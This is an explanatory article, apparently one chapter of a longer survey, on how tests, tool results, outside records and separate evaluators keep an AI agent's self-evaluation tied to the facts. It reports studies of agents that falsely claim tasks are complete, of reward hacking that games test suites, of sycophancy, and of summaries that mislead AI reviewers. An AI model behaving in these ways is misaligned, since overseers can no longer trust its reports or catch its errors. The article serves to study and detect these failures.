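# External checks on AI systems: using tools, tests, retrieval and review to keep self-evaluation tied to the facts

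## Self-evaluation, external checks and approval-seeking

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Developers increasingly run these models as agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a system built on a language model that observes its surroundings (such as files or the output of tools), acts on them (such as by running code or sending a message), and repeats this until a stopping condition is met. An agent needs some way to decide whether each step was good and when the work is finished, and the simplest is to let the model decide. This is called self-evaluation, in which a model, or a copy of it, judges the model's own output. Self-evaluation takes few resources and applies to any task that someone can put into words. Its weakness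 is that the model judges the work using the same knowledge that produced it. An external check adds information the model did not produce, such as the result of running a program, a retrieved document, or sales figures from the week after a change went live.

For example, an agent might maintain an online shop's billing program. Customers complain that invoices are wrong whenever an order includes a refund. The agent reads the code, rewrites a few lines and reports that the program now works. That report may be true, but it may also rest on a mistake about how refunds work or make half-finished work look complete. The wording could be much the same in every case.

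### The loop and its two time scales

The repair follows a loop common to most systems of this kind. A generator (here the agent) produces a candidate patch. An evaluator judges the patch, and may be the same model, another model, a person, a program or a measurement. A selection step then keeps or discards the patch, and the next round starts from whatever was kept.

Within a single task, the model's weights (the billions of numbers set in training) normally stay fixed. Only text changes: the code, the agent's notes, and the error messages that accumulate in its context, which is the text the model reads before it writes more. Most of that text disappears when the task ends, and the next task starts with the same model. But Chen and colleagues also describe agents that save notes, instructions and scripts for later sessions, and systems that adjust their weights while in use.

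In training, developers run the loop over many problems and use the verdicts to change the model's weights, making outputs like the accepted ones more likely. A wrong verdict during the repair leaves the shop with one bad patch, but the same mistake repeated over many similar training problems can affect every patch the model writes from then on.

The usual method is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial, error and reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat reads the temperature, switches the heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random. Choices that earn reward become more frequent, until it heats a cold room and leaves a warm one alone. For a language model, the prompt replaces the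 room temperature, and a whole answer counts as one action and usually gets a single score.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that score comes from people, indirectly, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions, collect people's choices between pairs of answers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model π to maximise

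E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D_KL measures how far π's probabilities for answers have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty for moving. Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and hard optimisation tends to produce answers for which the approximation is bad.

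Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains that allow this: mathematics, code with tests, formal proofs, facts that a database can confirm, and games with a winner. The method mostly can't be used for open-ended helpfulness. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), it is attractive because a model can't flatter a program that runs tests, but can find flaws to exploit in a learned scorer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* counts only one remaining failure, solutions that pass the check without being correct, which is true almost by definition but still a large exception. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program that checks only final answers gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

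### Ground truth, proxies and gates

Ground truth is the fact that settles whether an output is right, regardless of what any model writes about it. For the billing program, it is whether the program computes the correct total for every order the shop will take, including kinds of order that nobody has thought of yet. No one can check this directly, so the shop relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in, such as forty tests that each pair an order with its correct total. If the program fails a correct test, it is wrong, but passing all forty shows only that it avoids those particular errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from this asymmetry and treats a failure as much more reliable evidence than a pass.

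A gate is a rule that lets a change take effect only if the evaluator accepts it. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea. J(p) is the true quality of a program p, and V(p, q) is the gate's decision on replacing p with q, with 1 meaning accept and 0 meaning reject. J may be impossible to compute, but V must always finish with an answer. The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements (V(p, q) = 1 implies J(q) > J(p)) and complete if it accepts all of them (J(q) > J(p) implies V(p, q) = 1).

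No gate can judge every possible pair of programs correctly. Someone could write a patch that runs the gate on itself, then computes wrong totals if the gate accepts it and right totals if the gate rejects it, so either decision would be a mistake. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what no program can decide about other programs. An ordinary patch for refunds does not contain a copy of the gate. The theorem rules out a perfect gate but doesn't show how often a decent one errs.

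Moser and colleagues' result about bounded checking seems more relevant to practice. If every evaluation stops after a fixed number of steps and the list of candidates is finite, a search through the list can get the bounded score exactly right. But they also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. For the shop, this would be a series of patches, each of which passes one more of the forty tests but breaks some kind of order that no test covers.

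This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Goodhart originally observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Lambert also gives the familiar later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Wang and colleagues explain that the proxy and the goal agree well on ordinary outputs, but strong optimisation pushes the model towards unusual outputs that the evaluator's training data hardly covered. Passing all forty tests is good evidence about a program if the programmer never saw them, but weaker evidence after a thousand rounds of selection on the pass rate. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. Under Goodhart's law, the model does improve on the measure, but the measure only approximates the goal. The result, a high score on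 the proxy without the achievement it stood for, is called reward hacking.

A grounding channel brings evidence the model did not produce into the loop. The evidence may reach the generator (the agent sees which tests failed), the evaluator (a reviewer sees the shop's accounts) or training (test results set the reward). *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) defines grounding broadly, as corrective influence from information or constraints that do more than reproduce what the current model would generate. A proof checker therefore counts, although it provides no observations of the world.

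An evaluator's access to evidence matters as much as its capability. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) distinguish in-band from out-of-band evaluators. An in-band evaluator sees only what the generator wrote or produced. A second model that reads the agent's report, the patch and the entire conversation is in-band, however capable it is. An out-of-band evaluator reads the state of the world through its own access, which the generator cannot alter. For the shop, this could be a separate process that compares new invoices with the refunds the payment company recorded. Park and Choi set three conditions for a signal that an agent cannot game: the values are stored where the agent cannot write, an independent process produces them, and they cannot be established from the transcript alone. The last condition seems more to describe when an out-of-band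 evaluator is necessary than to provide protection. They accept that an in-band evaluator is enough when the patch itself contains the evidence of success.

Whether the forty tests count as an out-of-band check depends on how they are run. If the agent runs them and pastes the output into its report, anyone who reads only the report has to trust that the output is genuine. If a separate process runs them from a copy that the agent cannot edit, the result is out-of-band. Even then, the result covers only forty orders, and an evaluator with fully independent access can still measure the wrong thing.

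### Stagnation, self-confirmation and approval-seeking

A loop that reports success without achieving it may be suffering from any of three failures, and they call for different remedies.

A system stagnates when it rewords its work without improving it. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a system that takes its own outputs as inputs, receives no outside evidence, and changes its outputs less with each round. A coding agent in this state might reread its patch, rename a variable, add a comment and describe the result as more robust. In productive iteration, by contrast, each step brings in new information, applies a verifiable operation, or tests a hypothesis against an outside constraint.

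DeVilling's further claim that even a perfect reasoner would stall without outside input seems too strong, because the mathematics supports only a narrower claim. Zenil and colleagues invoke the data-processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I measures shared information. Let X be the refund rules that the shop's accountant applies, Y everything in the model's weights and context, and Z the revised patch. If Y contains no trace of a rule, rereading cannot put that rule into Z. But Zenil and colleagues add that finite procedures differ in how much of the available information they make usable, so a second look can find an arithmetic slip without new evidence.

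In self-confirmation, a generator and an evaluator share the same errors, so the evaluation reinforces them. Suppose the model has wrongly learned that a refund leaves the sales tax unchanged in this shop's country. The agent writes the rule into the patch, then writes a new test that expects the same wrong total, and the test passes. A copy of the model reviews the patch and finds no fault. As a hypothetical example, if 20 of every 100 repairs are wrong, a reviewer who misses one error in ten, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, lets 2 of them through, while a reviewer with all the same mistaken rules lets through all 20. As Zenil and colleagues put it, when one model family supplies both the proposal and the judgement, a good score may reflect growing agreement rather than growing competence. In training, the damage lasts because rewards that a model assigns to itself can make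 its confident mistakes more frequent.

Approval-seeking is behaviour that aims at a favourable verdict, whether or not the work deserves one. It need not involve a deliberate plan to deceive. Towards users it takes the form of sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy, which models can learn from human feedback when raters prefer agreeable answers. Towards a grader it may look like thoroughness. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for agents that skipped the harder parts of long tasks, then handed in summaries that implied completion. The post draws on one researcher's experience, mostly with two Anthropic models on unusually difficult work. It tentatively suggests that poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training left behind a collection of habits, and it does not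 conclude that the agents deliberately planned to deceive.

Researchers do not always distinguish these failures. Park and Choi use "progress mirage" for a loop that reports advancement while real outcomes stagnate or get worse, but their description does not explain why the evaluator was so lenient. Chen and colleagues treat reward hacking as a special case of the self-confirming loop. That classification seems poor, because a model can also learn to hack a test suite or a human rater, neither of which shares the model's weights.

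Imagining a different evaluator with the same facts helps distinguish approval-seeking from a shared error. Approval-seeking output should change to suit the new evaluator, perhaps by adding special handling for test cases when the evaluator is a test suite, or longer, more confident summaries when it is a human reader, though a habit fixed by training may take further training to shift. A shared error would remain, since the model would apply its wrong tax rule for any audience. Stagnation is visible without changing the evaluator, because further rounds add wording while the invoices stay the same.

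An external check may therefore fix one failure and leave another. If the agent sees the results of the forty tests, stagnation should ease, because a failed test is new evidence. Self-confirmation eases only if whoever wrote the tests did not make the same tax mistake. Approval-seeking may shift to passing the tests by any means, since a patch that recognises the forty test orders and returns their stored totals passes them all.

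A reviewer built on a different model might know the correct tax rule and catch the shared error. But it does not observe the shop, and a persuasive summary could mislead it too. Redwood Research describes write-ups that convinced AI reviewers that the work had succeeded when it had not, occasionally even when the reviewers had been instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating.

If the verdict comes from a comparison with the payment company's records, it does not depend on how persuasively the agent words its report. But those records arrive late. If the comparison returns only "accepted" or "rejected", the agent learns at most one bit of information from each patch and may keep rearranging the same code. The records also don't cover everything in the report, so the agent can still oversell whatever they leave out. These conclusions follow from the definitions, and real systems may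 behave differently. Experiments are needed to show which checks, using what evidence, prevent which failures.

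## Finding where the evidence of success lies

Before choosing an evaluator, a designer has to know which fact would settle whether the work succeeded and where to find it. If an agent in charge of a shop's billing program reports that refunds now work, a reviewer could read the patch, run the program, query the payment company's records or wait for next month's complaints. These sources provide evidence about different things. Even a careful reading of the patch, for example, won't show whether a particular customer got her money back.

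One way to locate the evidence is to imagine a competent reviewer who has plenty of time and everything the agent produced, but access to nothing else. If the reviewer could tell whether the work succeeded by reading, the evidence is in the output. If they would have to run something, the evidence is in the result of that run. If they would need access to another system, it is in the state of that system, and if that access wouldn't settle the question until later, the evidence doesn't exist yet. Sometimes two reviewers could have all the facts and still disagree about whether the work succeeded. A better evaluator won't help then, because nobody has agreed on what counts as success.

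| Where the evidence lies | Example | Suitable evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| In the output itself | A signup page must contain a form, an email field and 40 to 80 words of text | A program that checks each requirement, or a separate model that reads the complete page |
| In a program run | A patch must compute the right totals for a set of known orders | Tests that a separate process runs on the patch |
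| In the state of an outside system | A customer's refund must reach the payment company | A query of the payment records through access that the agent cannot alter |
| Only later | A new signup page must bring in customers who stay | A measurement after a fixed period, compared with the old page |
| Nowhere agreed | The website should feel friendlier | The people who asked for it, once they have settled what counts |

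Most real jobs belong in several rows, so it helps to split the agent's report into separate claims. The patch is enough to check "I changed the rounding rule", but checking "all totals are now correct" requires running the program, and checking "the affected customers have their refunds" requires the payment records. An evaluator suitable for the first claim may be useless for the third.

The classification also shows where building an outside evaluator would waste money. Each service needs its own evaluator, because signs of progress differ between services. Park and Choi think this cost exceeds the benefit for short, one-off jobs and for jobs whose completion is visible in the transcript. They also warn against fixing a reward before anyone has decided what to measure. A shop could turn "friendlier" into a survey score, but that score would be a proxy and have all the usual problems of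 proxies.

Park and Choi became interested in this after observing an agent loop that ran a consumer web service for about six weeks and 61 cycles. The loop judged its own work by whether a cycle had produced a new analysis. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while signups, payments, traffic and search indexing stayed at zero or flat. The agent described the stagnation, but that description counted as a new analysis and therefore as progress. In the cycles after a switch to an outside evaluator that checked for real results, the agent moved from analysis to releasing changes. This was a single uncontrolled case, and the switch changed both what the evaluator could see and what it rewarded, so Park and Choi ran a controlled pilot.

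### The Park and Choi pilot

The agent's task was to edit a small website so that more visitors signed up. In each cycle, it proposed a change and an evaluator accepted or rejected it. Accepted changes went live. After a rejection, the site went back to the last accepted version and the agent received feedback before trying again. Each run lasted six cycles, and the agent had the same model, tools and task throughout.

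The visitors were simulated. A program measured four properties of the site: whether the landing page had a clear invitation to sign up, how large the page was, how many steps the signup took and how long the text was. It combined these into a probability of signing up, which it applied to a fixed group of visitors. Because it reused the same random numbers throughout a run, the number of signups could change only if the site changed. The simulator ran on a separate network, and before every run Park and Choi confirmed that the agent could not reach it.

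Park and Choi compared three evaluators. The first relied on the agent's own claim, accepting any change for which the agent had edited files and given a reason. The second was a stronger model than the agent. It read the complete files, the differences from the live version, the agent's summary and its own past verdicts, but no signup counts. It was instructed to demand evidence and reject changes by default, and warned that decorative additions could bloat the page and put visitors off. The third accepted a change only if simulated signups rose. Park and Choi ran each condition three times, for 18 cycles per condition and 54 in total.

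The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups stayed the same or fell in 56% of them. That share happened to be the same in all three conditions, so the evaluators faced a similar mix of good and bad proposals.

| Evaluator | Changes accepted, of 18 | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Real improvements rejected | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 18 | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
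| Stronger model reading the files | 9 | 44% | 37.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated signups | 8 | 0%, by definition | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Signup figures are averages over three runs. The starting average was 33.3, and every condition ended well above that because the agent fixed large, obvious faults in the original site during the first cycle. The differences between conditions appeared later, when no obvious improvements were left.

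The first run under the agent's own claim shows how this happened. The site started at 33 signups. The agent removed two unnecessary steps, and signups rose to 47. It then rewrote a passive landing page with a headline about benefits and a clear invitation to sign up, which raised the count to 95, and removed a verification step, which raised it to 104. In the fourth cycle it added text about the product's popularity, and signups fell by 6. A new email field on the landing page lost 1 more, and a testimonial from a named customer lost another 6, leaving the site at 91. The agent claimed all six changes as improvements, but only the first three were. An evaluator with access to the count would have rejected the last three and kept the site at 104 or better.

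The stronger model did better than the agent's own claim, but not by much. It accepted 4 of the 10 harmful changes and 5 of the 8 improvements. A judge with no information would accept both kinds at about the same rate, and with only 18 cycles, the difference between 40% and 63% could easily be chance. The model's explanations sounded sensible. For example, it accepted a styled banner with a list of benefits because the change looked clean and likely to reduce friction, but signups fell by 23. It could work out the page's size and the text's length from the files, but it couldn't know how much each mattered to the simulated visitors.

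The judge rejected 3 of the 8 improvements (37.5%), but these rejections look less like mistakes on inspection. One improvement removed a verification step, which raised signups by 7. The judge's reason for rejecting it was that it would merely inflate the number of unverified signups, and Park and Choi concede that this objection is sound in real-world terms. The other two gained 15 and 16 signups, and the judge rejected them because the rewrite might have broken some links. Working links are not among the four properties that the simulator measured, so a site with broken links could still have scored well. Because all three rejections concerned something the metric did not measure, the accepted regressions are better evidence of the judge's limits than the rejected improvements.

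### The same judge with a visible specification

If the judge failed because it lacked evidence, it should succeed once it has that evidence. Park and Choi tested this with a second task, in which the page had to meet five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps and 40 to 80 words of text. Every evaluator received the list. The share of the judge's accepted changes that brought no gain fell from 44% to zero, and the judge accepted every change that met another requirement. The agent kept polishing the wording after meeting all five requirements, and the judge correctly rejected those edits as adding nothing.

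In an earlier version of this test, the judge saw only part of the files, and 17% of the changes it accepted made no improvement. The error disappeared after Park and Choi gave it the complete files, the differences from the live version and its own past verdicts. So even for tasks in the table's first row, a designer has to check that the evaluator receives the whole output.

When changes were accepted on the agent's own claim, half of them still brought no gain. The agent had the same list of requirements and access to the evidence, but it never looked at the evidence.

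The comparison is imperfect because the second task is also much easier. The judge only had to count five requirements, which a short program could have done. A model might struggle with a visible specification of two hundred pages. Bad changes also did less damage on the second task, where they left the score unchanged, than on the first, where the ones the judge accepted all reduced signups. The result supports using a model judge for a short, explicit specification, but provides little evidence about longer ones.

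### A verdict without the numbers

The outside evaluator's second advantage in the main comparison was that it told the agent how many signups each change had gained or lost, so the agent might have learned which kinds of change to propose. To isolate the effect of the gate, Park and Choi did three more runs in which the agent learned only whether the evaluator had accepted each change.

Final signups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 with the numbers. Half of the proposals brought no gain, compared with 56% before. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from rejecting bad changes, and the numbers added little that three runs could detect. This somewhat weakens the worry that an agent given only a verdict would keep rearranging the same material. However, six cycles on a site with obvious faults are a weak test, and a longer search for subtler improvements might depend much more on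 detailed feedback.

This would be convenient for designers if it proved true, because an evaluator that returns only "accepted" or "rejected" gives the agent less information about how the measurement works, and so less to exploit.

### How far the pilot can be trusted

Three runs per condition are too few to rank the final outcomes. The runs with full outside feedback ended at 130, 117 and 92, and the lowest is barely above the 86.7 average for the judge's condition. The three evaluators also judged different proposals, because the runs diverged after the first decision. Park and Choi used only one agent model, one judge and one open-ended task.

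Some of the most striking numbers follow from the rules. An evaluator that accepts only increases in signups cannot accept a decrease, so its error rate is zero by definition, as Park and Choi acknowledge. For the same reason, its final count always equals its highest count. The experiment was needed to find out how often the other two evaluators went wrong and how high signups rose in each condition.

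The preregistration was also incomplete. Park and Choi wrote down their hypotheses and thresholds before the measurements, but had not finished the procedure meant to freeze them. They then changed the definition of the main error. The draft counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect, while the published figures also count accepted changes that did harm. Under the original definition, all three evaluators have an error rate of zero, because every bad change the first two accepted on this task reduced signups. The new definition is clearly more sensible, and Park and Choi report both, but readers should treat the pilot as exploratory.

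The most important objection is that the simulator's designers chose the four properties and their weights. If they had made it reward testimonials, some of the judge's errors would have been correct decisions. Park and Choi reply that real websites behave similarly. They cite research on large online experiments in which, by some reports, about two-thirds of the ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the metric or made it worse. This makes it believable that a judge would often go wrong on a real site too, but we can't infer from it whether the rate would be 44% or 10%. Park and Choi claim only that the gap exists and that it runs in the direction they found.

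The simulator's metric was also too narrow. It measured only signups, so removing email verification counted as an improvement, even though a real business might end up with a list of fake addresses. An evaluator that accepts only positive changes also rejects harmless maintenance that leaves the count unchanged. The simulator also responded instantly and without noise, while real signups vary from day to day, so a real gate would sometimes reject a good change after a bad day. A designer may therefore want a second reviewer to look for damage that the metric doesn't cover. The model judge would have been useful in that role in this pilot.

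### Reports of success when the task has failed

In the pilot, the agent could not have known its effect on signups, so its claims were at worst overconfident guesses. But when an agent tells a customer "your refund has been processed", a database shows whether the refund exists, and the agent's own calls to that database usually provide strong clues. Advani (2026) studied how often agents claim success in such cases when the state of the system shows failure, in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*.

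The larger part of the study covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from a public benchmark, with agents built on eight models. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one, regardless of what the agent said. Agents failed in 1,730 conversations, which Advani sorted by the wording of the last message. In 616 of these failures (36%), the agent claimed to have done the job, so false success occurred in about 6% of all conversations. In another 44% of failures, the agent admitted that it could not finish, asked for confirmation or handed over to a person. The rest were ambiguous. In a human check of 200 of the clearer cases, the labels matched Advani's 91.5% of the time.

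False success ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Advani found that this model often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This fits the idea that a second party with its own access to the system discourages false reports or catches them in time. But there were only 15 such cases in a single telecom setting, and Advani does not claim to have shown the cause.

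In a second benchmark, coding agents operate personal apps such as email and payments, then write "success" or "fail" into a database. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had written "success". This figure covers only the two agent designs that ever reported failure, and it is a poor guide to current agents because the models were from the generation of GPT-4o. It is useful mainly because the labels do not depend on anyone's interpretation of the agent's wording.

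Advani then asked five language models to judge roughly 300 of the customer-service conversations. Their judgments were measured by AUROC, here the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.640, when the agent's closing message was removed. With that message left in, it scored 0.576, or 0.632 if it also received the full task specification.

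These judges had far more evidence than the judge in Park and Choi's pilot. They could read the agent's calls and the replies, and in one version of the test they were told exactly what the agent should have done. Advani concludes that they had the information and failed to use it. The judges also treated honest failures as more suspicious than false successes, so a confident closing message seems to have swayed them. All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

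A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. The comparison favours the classifier because it had learned from conversations with known outcomes, while the judges had no examples. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.67 to 0.70 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. Advani recommends using it to decide which conversations a person should look at first.

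The customer-service results are better evidence that model judges miss false success than the app benchmark results, although the app benchmark results look stronger, with 0.95 for the classifier and at best 0.537 for a judge. Those two scores measure different things. Advani compared false successes with honest failures on the app benchmark, so the agent had failed in every case. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, and a perfect judge would answer "no" every time and score about 0.5. The classifier learned to predict which failed agents would claim success, which doesn't test whether the task succeeded.

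For the shop, querying the payment records is more direct than using a classifier or a judge. Those methods are substitutes for when no one can run the query, or when running it every time would take too many resources.

### Evidence that the agent already had

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents make fewer false claims when they can see their work. The agents used robot arms on 30 tasks, such as building a block house from a picture or placing dominoes so that they topple onto a bell. They received camera images and decided for themselves when they had finished, while a separate program scored the physical result. The agents were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra, so the findings can't be explained by old models.

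In simulation, Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. Across all episodes, Claude Code claimed completion 94.6% of the time, and 26.0% of those claims were false. For Codex, the figures were 91.8% and 21.8%. A completion claim from either agent therefore added little information beyond the agent's usual success rate.

Bai and colleagues then took the false claims from 23 of the tasks and showed a fresh model the last images the agent had received. The fresh model recognised the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the fresh model was the same underlying model as the agent, but without the episode's history. A lack of ability or of visual evidence therefore can't account for most of these errors. A judge that always reported failure would score 100% on this measure, so anyone who wants to use a fresh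 model to approve or reject work also needs to know how often it rejects successful work.

The two agents made most of these false claims without checking again (69.7% for Claude Code and 92.1% for Codex). They may have expected their last action to work and reported that expectation. Self-confirmation doesn't explain this well, at least for Codex, because a fresh copy with the same weights often noticed the problem. The results also don't prove that the agents were seeking approval, because an agent that had stopped checking would produce the same results.

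Household simulations show a similar pattern with other models. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called VIGIL that scores the state of the world separately from the agent's final report. GPT-5.4 ended 54.0% of its episodes with a report that did not match the world, and Claude Sonnet 4 ended 69.9% that way. Across the ten models analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Some models had the opposite problem. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes, but in 201 of them it kept moving until it ran out of steps and never reported success. A benchmark with a single score would count those 201 episodes as failures, the same as episodes in which the agent never found the right room.

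One remedy is to tell agents when an individual action fails. VIGIL tested this by signalling when an object was out of reach or a path was blocked. With these signals, several models completed more tasks and reported them correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4, false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but episodes without any report rose by 8.5 points and overall success rose by only 0.9 points.

Bai and colleagues added checks on whether the robot had properly grasped or placed each object. The checks agreed with human labels 88.6% of the time, but reporting their results to the agent only reduced the share of failures that ended in a completion claim from 87.5% (14 of 16) to 81.2% (13 of 16), with 60 episodes per condition. Automatic retries reduced the share further, to 75.0%, but this was because failures increased to 20, while false claims rose to 15.

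Checks on individual steps can miss a failure of the whole task. In a test on a real robot, Claude Code placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, then wrongly declared the task complete. Checking each placement could confirm that every domino was standing where the robot had put it, even though the row failed to reach the bell. The evaluator has to look at the whole row or, better still, release the pendulum and see whether the bell rings.

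## Returning tool results and test runs to the model as it works

The result of an external check can determine whether an output is accepted, as simulated signups did in Park and Choi's pilot, or it can go back to the model as evidence for the next attempt. Coding agents usually do both. A failed test blocks the patch, and the error message enters the agent's context before it rewrites the code. Blocking bad patches is fairly clearly useful, but it is harder to show that the error message helps much more than just letting the agent try again.

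### The verify-then-revise loop

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, described an early form of this loop. Suppose a customer asks the shop how much she will get back for a partly returned order, and the model answers by writing a short program. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The model drafts the program.
2. It calls a tool, here a Python interpreter, which returns an error message or the program's final value.
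3. The model writes a critique, guided by a few worked examples and the question "What's the problem with the above answer?"
4. It writes a new program, with the question, the old program and the critique in its context.
5. The loop goes back to the tool. It stops when the model's critique reports no fault, when the result no longer changes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The model still judges the result in step 3. An interpreter output of $47.50 shows what the model's program computes, but not whether the shop owes the customer that amount. A test with a known total would settle that.

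Gou and colleagues used a different tool for each kind of task. For factual questions it was a Google search that returned up to 400 characters from the top page. For offensive language it was an automatic scoring service, whose result reached the model as a sentence such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". They also ran the loop without any tool, leaving the model to produce its own evidence. These are the results for the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023:

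| Task | First answer | Revised without a tool | Revised with a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ, factual questions | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
| HotpotQA, questions needing several facts | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 |
| SVAMP, school mathematics | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 |
| TabMWP, mathematics with tables | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
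| Chance of toxic text (lower is better) | 19.2% | 22.3% | 4.0% |

The scores for factual questions measure word overlap with a reference answer, and those for mathematics are the percentage solved.

Search clearly mattered for the factual questions, where the average gain was 7.7 points with it and 2.3 without. The interpreter mattered much less. On GSM8K, ChatGPT gained 5.7 points with the interpreter and 4.5 when it rechecked its answers without it, perhaps because a program's output is weak evidence when there is no known answer to compare it with. An older model, text-davinci-003, needed the interpreter on GSM8K, where it gained 2.1 points with it and lost 1.8 without. On SVAMP, it lost 3.3 points either way.

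The same scoring service supplied both the feedback and the final score for toxicity. That result looks the most impressive, but it shows only that the model can lower the service's score, and people might still find the text offensive.

Smaller models also gained less from the same tool. On TabMWP, the loop added 16.0 points for LLaMA-2 with 70 billion weights, 9.4 with 13 billion and 4.7 with 7 billion.

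### When a round of review helps

A round of review can fix wrong answers, but it can also break right ones. Let a be the share of answers that are right before the round, f the share of wrong answers that the round fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. Afterwards, the right answers are those that survived plus those that the round fixed:

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

The change is (1 − a)f − ab, which is positive only if

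f/b > a/(1 − a)

Suppose 80 of every 100 patches from the shop's agent are right, and a review fixes 20% of the wrong ones and breaks 5% of the right ones. The review fixes 4 patches and breaks 4, so accuracy stays at 80%. If it instead fixes 40% of the wrong patches and breaks 1% of the right ones, accuracy rises to 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.872, or 87.2%.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and shows that the required ratio of f to b rises steeply with initial accuracy. The ratio must exceed 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a review that breaks more than 1 in 19 right answers does net harm even if it fixes every wrong one.

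For example, *BiVerify* (2026) describes a method that checks mathematical solutions both backward and forward. It corrected 261 wrong answers, made 22 correct answers wrong, and raised accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7%. These figures imply that it fixed about 40% of the wrong answers (f) and spoiled about 4% of the correct ones (b). At the same rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would gain less than half a percentage point.

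In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng apply the same threshold to models that repeatedly revise their own answers. They measured both rates on two sets of mathematics problems and one of general reasoning questions. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. (These add up to eight models, but the abstract says seven.) The models that avoided a loss were the ones that changed fewer than 0.5% of their right answers to wrong ones.

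That 0.5% boundary is specific to these models and questions and doesn't follow from the formula. With b at 0.5%, a model at 80% accuracy breaks even by fixing 2% of its wrong answers, but a model at 95% has to fix 9.5%. No experiment could refute the inequality, because it only compares the number of answers fixed with the number broken. But rates measured on some problems may not hold for others. Reitich found that they predicted accuracy well on new problems from the same source, but could fail when the mix of problems changed.

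Liu and Meng also changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. For GPT-4o-mini, b fell from 2% to zero, and the result changed from a 6.2-point loss to a 0.2-point gain. A 2% rate can lower the score by at most 2 points per round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The new prompt prevented the loss but produced very few net corrections.

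An external check can lower b in the same way. Suppose the model revises only the answers the check flags. If the check flags a share d of wrong answers and revision fixes a share r of those, then f = dr. If it flags a share e of right answers and revision breaks a share s of those, then b = es. A correct test never fails a right program, so e and b are zero and the round cannot reduce accuracy. If the shop's forty tests catch 60% of wrong patches and the agent repairs half of those, f is 30% and accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. The other 40% of wrong patches pass all forty tests, so more rounds won't fix them.

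If f and b stay constant over many rounds, accuracy approaches f/(f + b) wherever it started. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, give a formula of this kind for accuracy after t rounds:

Acc_t = Upp − α^t(Upp − Acc_0)

In this notation, the ceiling Upp is f/(f + b) and α is 1 − f − b. In the first shop example the ceiling is 0.20/0.25, or 80%, which is why nothing changed. In the second it is 97.6%, and three successive rounds would give 87.2%, 91.4% and 94.0%. Real gains probably shrink faster, because the easiest errors are likely to be fixed first.

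### Correction without outside evidence

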